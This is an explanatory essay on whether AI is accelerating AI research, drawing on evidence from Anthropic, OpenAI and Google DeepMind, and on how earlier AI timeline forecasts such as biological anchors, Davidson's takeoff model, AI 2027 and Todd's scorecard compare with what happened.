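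Even feedback above the threshold might not last. Suppose training involves two processes whose costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. If they cost the same today, eliminating the cost of that one would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements but ran out of them after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding more.

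Neither of Whitfill and Wu's equations includes data, which could be another bottleneck. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Data may not slow AI progress if AI can also produce or select better data. But if better data has to come from people or the physical world, more AI researchers will help less than either equation implies.

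Higher revenue from better AI pays for more chips, which lead to still better AI. This makes a wider acceleration possible even if a software-only one is not, but it would be slower because companies have to build data centres.

### Evidence from three companies

If computing power were a tight bottleneck, a company could hand more and more research to AI and the pace of research would change little. METR's investigation of Anthropic estimated that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the change. The estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration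 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves outsiders unable to check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms two to three times as fast. If σ is 1 and labour and computing power have equal weights, as Cotra assumes, the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in research effort. That makes it four to nine times, or perhaps ten times allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

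The assumption about σ matters a great deal here. With equal weights and fixed computing power, these are the increases in labour needed:

| Elasticity σ | To double research effort | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |

If AI labour has doubled or tripled research effort at Anthropic, σ is unlikely to be near zero. But σ could still be low if computing power has a smaller weight than labour, or if AI helps researchers learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second equation allows for the latter through x, which they assume AI does not change.

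AI labour may also not be the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration across the industry to April 2024, when AI could do little research. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to work through problems step by step. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with comments from later years) that OpenAI drove that acceleration and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have had the same one-off gain later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

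This explanation doesn't apply to evidence from OpenAI, which concerns pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

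That does not mean research sped up sevenfold. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated improvements all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. The test set was also small and came from OpenAI's own code. And loss leaves out much of what companies have achieved. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

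The main problem with OpenAI's curve is that loss falls both when a company uses more computing power and when it finds better algorithms. The two equations differ in what they predict about algorithms when computing power is fixed, so the curve can't help to decide between them unless OpenAI also publishes how much computing power went into each model.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. A shortage of computing power would explain this. A shortage of human attention would explain it equally well, because people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor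 in recent gains. The situation may have changed between the two reports, but an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

### Tests that would separate the equations

The most direct test would be an experiment inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Using AI labour instead of people would make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

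Asking managers about a doubling of labour would reveal whether the elasticity is near zero, where extra researchers achieve nothing, but would do little to distinguish other values. With equal weights, twice the labour raises research effort 1.33-fold when σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold when it is 1, and 1.47-fold when it is 2.58, and few managers could tell these apart. With ten times the labour, the range is 1.8-fold to 4.6-fold. An experiment should therefore use large differences in labour, which AI makes affordable.

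Choosing between Whitfill and Wu's two equations also requires varying the size of the main model. Suppose a company's research staff and research computing power stay the same while its training runs become ten times as large. The simpler equation predicts no change in research effort, while the other implies that the company can run only a tenth as many frontier experiments and that, if σ is near zero, its research effort falls by 90%. Yearly figures for research staff, research computing power and training computing power would let outsiders look for this effect and replace the assumed ratio of one third.

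Companies could also train a model with this year's algorithms on last year's amount of computing power, as Davidson recommends, and publish how much efficiency has improved. Their records of small experiments would help too, by showing how often ideas that work at a thousandth of full size also work in the main model. If they nearly always do, researchers need few frontier experiments, and a fixed supply of chips would hold AI back much less than the second equation implies.

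## What past forecasts show about trusting models

Until companies publish such figures, planners deciding how far to trust a model can at least look at how earlier models did. Forecasters have been predicting human-level AI for decades, some by calculation and some by intuition. Some of the dates they predicted have passed. Others are still years away, but researchers can already check many of the assumptions behind them.

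### Dates taken from the human brain

The oldest models predict human-level AI once computers can match the estimated number of operations the human brain performs each second. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method to predict human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. That same year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, and he has kept to that date. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%.

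Moravec's 2010 date was wrong, and the later dates are still in the future. AI Futures Project considers the method's record surprisingly good, because these forecasts seem to have held up better than most people's beliefs at the time. Legg's 50% is also within the 35% to 65% chance that Lifland and colleagues gave in November 2026 that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

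But people have made many predictions about AI, and the ones that still look plausible are easy to remember. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had failed. Picking the best three from a long list overstates the forecasters' skill, just as picking the highest-scoring project overstates its value. Moravec used the same general approach to get dates 30 years apart, so anyone who credits the approach has to say which date counts.

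Legg's forecast will also be hard to judge when 2028 comes. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast like Legg's therefore scores 0.25 either way.

The main fault of these early models is structural, because they left out the cost of training an AI. A computer as fast as a brain is no use until someone trains an AI to run on it.

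### Cotra's growth rates

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when a developer could afford to train an AI as capable as a person. She made several estimates of the computing power this would take and weighted them. Her median forecast was 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a comparison by John Crox to check Cotra's assumptions against newer data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her largest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow by 30% a year but which grew by about 200%.

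These rates imply that she expected computing power itself to grow about 2.8-fold a year, against 3.6-fold in reality. Her model had to cover roughly a trillionfold increase in effective compute, and the time this takes at a steady rate shows how much each error matters:

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Cotra's rate for computing power, actual rate for algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
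| Actual rates for both | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years of error. The estimates of how much computing power training would take matter much less. If it takes ten times as much as Cotra thought, AI arrives 1.8 years later at her growth rate and one year later at the actual one. Astral Codex Ten reports that removing all but the most plausible anchor barely changes the forecast, though many critics had attacked her stranger anchors, such as one that counted all the computation in animals' brains during evolution.

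Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability. Even at 68% a year, the trillionfold increase would have taken 18 years. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system had become an easy task.

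This looks like a parameter error, since a better number nearly fixes the forecast. It is also partly structural, because a model with a single rate of algorithmic progress cannot represent the difference between easy and hard tasks. Cotra also made a smaller structural error by leaving out the growing length of training runs.

AI has so far kept improving fairly smoothly as effective compute has grown, which was the assumption that critics of Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report doubted most. Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to AI to make the report's calculation irrelevant. Even Holden Karnofsky, who defended the report on his blog Cold Takes, thought it treated AI as the product of brute-force trial and error, which he considered an unlikely way for AI to be developed.

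The model's forecast was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research blamed this partly on the model's use of single values for the main growth rates. A Monte Carlo simulation that drew the rate of algorithmic progress from a wide distribution would have given more weight to early dates and shown how much the forecast depended on that rate.

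Nobody can yet say that Cotra's date of 2050 was wrong, because transformative AI has not arrived. Researchers have checked her growth rates against data, but they can compare her date only with newer forecasts. It is closer to those forecasts than the median of 2060 given by AI researchers surveyed in 2022, although they were asked about a somewhat different milestone, machines better than people at every task.

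### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model takes its training requirement from Cotra's report and adds the effect of AI on AI research. It divides research on software and hardware into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the main result is that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Far superhuman AI would follow within another year.

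The model's original date for human-level AI was 2040 according to AI Futures Project and 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten. With updated growth rates for computing power and algorithms, it gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations did not change, so the shift of about a decade comes entirely from the new parameters. Epoch AI's GATE model, which uses a similar method, gives 2034 with its median parameters.

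The new date is only weak evidence that Davidson's equations are right. Many forecasters now expect a similar date, but they have seen the same growth data. AI had barely begun to speed up research by early 2026, so the data from 2020 to 2025 mostly tested the part of the model that came from Cotra. The prediction of a three-year transition has not yet been tested.

Re-running an old model also doesn't show what its author would have published with the right data. A forecaster who got 2030 as an answer in 2020 might well have looked for a mistake.

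The AI 2027 timelines model had more serious structural faults. The rebuilt version predicted the superhuman coder about five years later than the original had, but eleven months after its release the same forecasters expected an even harder milestone in 2027. The corrections were still justified. The old model's errors may have offset, by chance, an acceleration that had little weight in either model.

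### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

A detailed scenario makes many predictions that can be checked early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, where a grade of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company in AI 2027 reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, about six months after publication, which is a third of the predicted pace.

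| Measure | AI 2027 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The time horizon was harder to grade. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group first published, which contained an error.

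The overall estimate of pace depends on how one averages the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on about 65%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August 2026, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method.

The authors turn this grade into a forecast by stretching the story's timetable. The story begins in April 2025, or 2025.25, and reaches an Automated Coder at the start of 2027. At 75% of the pace, the date becomes:

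2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 = 2027.6

That is mid-2027. The same formula gives October 2027 at 70% and March 2027 at 90%. It assumes that the pace relative to the story stays constant. A further calculation in February, which allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, put the milestones another six months to a year later.

Several of the story's predictions about politics and society have not come true. The Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies have not reached the level of security that the story predicted for mid-2026. The survey that the authors chose to measure public attention to AI showed no increase, though they now think it was a poor measure. The story was more accurate in predicting that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, as a later analysis found a gap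 of about seven months.

The authors graded their own work and chose the measures and the way to average them. In August they dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Leaving out the coding score, which was behind pace, would raise the average, but they also dropped predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace. They published their figures in a spreadsheet, so others can redo the calculation. An outside grader would still be better, especially since Kokotajlo used the result as a reason to move his own forecast a month earlier.

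Naam uses data on real work instead of benchmarks and reaches a much less favourable verdict. At 80% success, the time horizons in AI 2027 are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google found inside their own companies.

In August, AI's estimated speed-up of software research was much further behind the story than most other measures. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's speed-up of overall progress was five months ahead of the story. The average grade of 75% had been a poor guide to the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

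Grading a story is also different from grading a probability forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. This exaggerated the change in the group's views, because its median was already later than its most likely year when the story came out.

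### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasts based on intuition and expert opinion have also been checked against what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

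| Measure | Forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
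| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most people on both of the tests in the table, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

He attributes his errors partly to having to choose between two trends. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. Extending the newer trend would have worked better, which counts in favour of simple extrapolation. But extending the longer trend would have been just as simple and would have done worse, so a forecaster still needed judgement, or luck, to pick the right one.

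Todd's error about mathematics was different because it concerned how one ability leads to another, so a better growth rate for test scores would not have corrected it. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought hard problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than problems that need new ideas.

Some forecasts overestimated AI progress. In a 2025 survey, forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best score was 81%. Todd's own median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by August 2026, and four had failed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This scorecard is small and unsigned, and it covers the most publicized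 predictions, which tend to be the boldest. Comparisons between forecasters therefore depend partly on who chose the questions.

Todd's results are also weaker evidence than the number of measures suggests. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will probably all be too low. Five measures whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence about a forecaster's bias as 1.2 independent measures. Forecasters who generally expect fast progress look better when it happens, and company leaders might have had the worst record if progress had slowed down.

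Intuition has had at least one notable success. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story based almost entirely on his own judgement. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the story's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots, AI that writes notes to itself while reasoning, and AI agents, though its predictions about politics and culture mostly did not. Nardo credits such successes largely to taking trend lines seriously even when they led to results that sounded like science fiction, so this kind of intuition has much in common with a simple model.

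### What near-term results say about the long term

Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster who is reliable about next year's test scores may be unreliable about human-level AI, which is further away and harder to define. The short-term record still helps somewhat if people's long-term views affect their short-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected machines to match humans before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The link is loose, since someone can expect rapid gains on tests but still think human-level AI is decades away because the tests leave out something important.

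Test results can also be misleading. Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. However, advance access to solutions cannot explain AI's success on open problems, which nobody had solved before.

Outsiders seldom check the models themselves. Sarma and colleagues say that most of the influential models were each built by a single team or individual, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results or look for coding errors. Crox's comparison and titotal's critique of AI 2027 are partial exceptions, and both revealed important problems.

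Forecasts of an AI takeover are far harder to test than forecasts of dates. If a takeover happens, there may be nobody left to use the result, and if none happens, the evidence may be weak even after decades. Suppose a planner equally trusts two models, one that gives a 5% chance of takeover by 2070 and one that gives 40%. If 2070 comes without a takeover, after more than 40 years of waiting, the planner should raise the probability that the first model is right only from 50% to 61% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)).

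### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect what it predicts. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace became a target for the whole industry, because companies believed they would fall behind if they missed it. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Its accuracy is therefore partly evidence of how well companies coordinated. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may likewise attract money and researchers that make it happen, while a forecast of disaster may lead people to prevent it.

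The AI Futures Project's forecasts are especially hard to score. The group wants governments and companies to slow AI down, but until August 2026 its members had not agreed on whether their forecast dates accounted for a slowdown. The group then decided that all its forecasts would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. If a treaty delays AI past 2027, the forecast for 2027 will be neither right nor wrong, because its assumption will not have held.

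The group could also publish a forecast that includes the chance of a deliberate slowdown. That forecast could be checked against what happens, whatever governments do. But an official deciding whether to support the treaty needs separate forecasts for a world with it and a world without it, and at most one of those can be checked. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how well they do on conditional ones.
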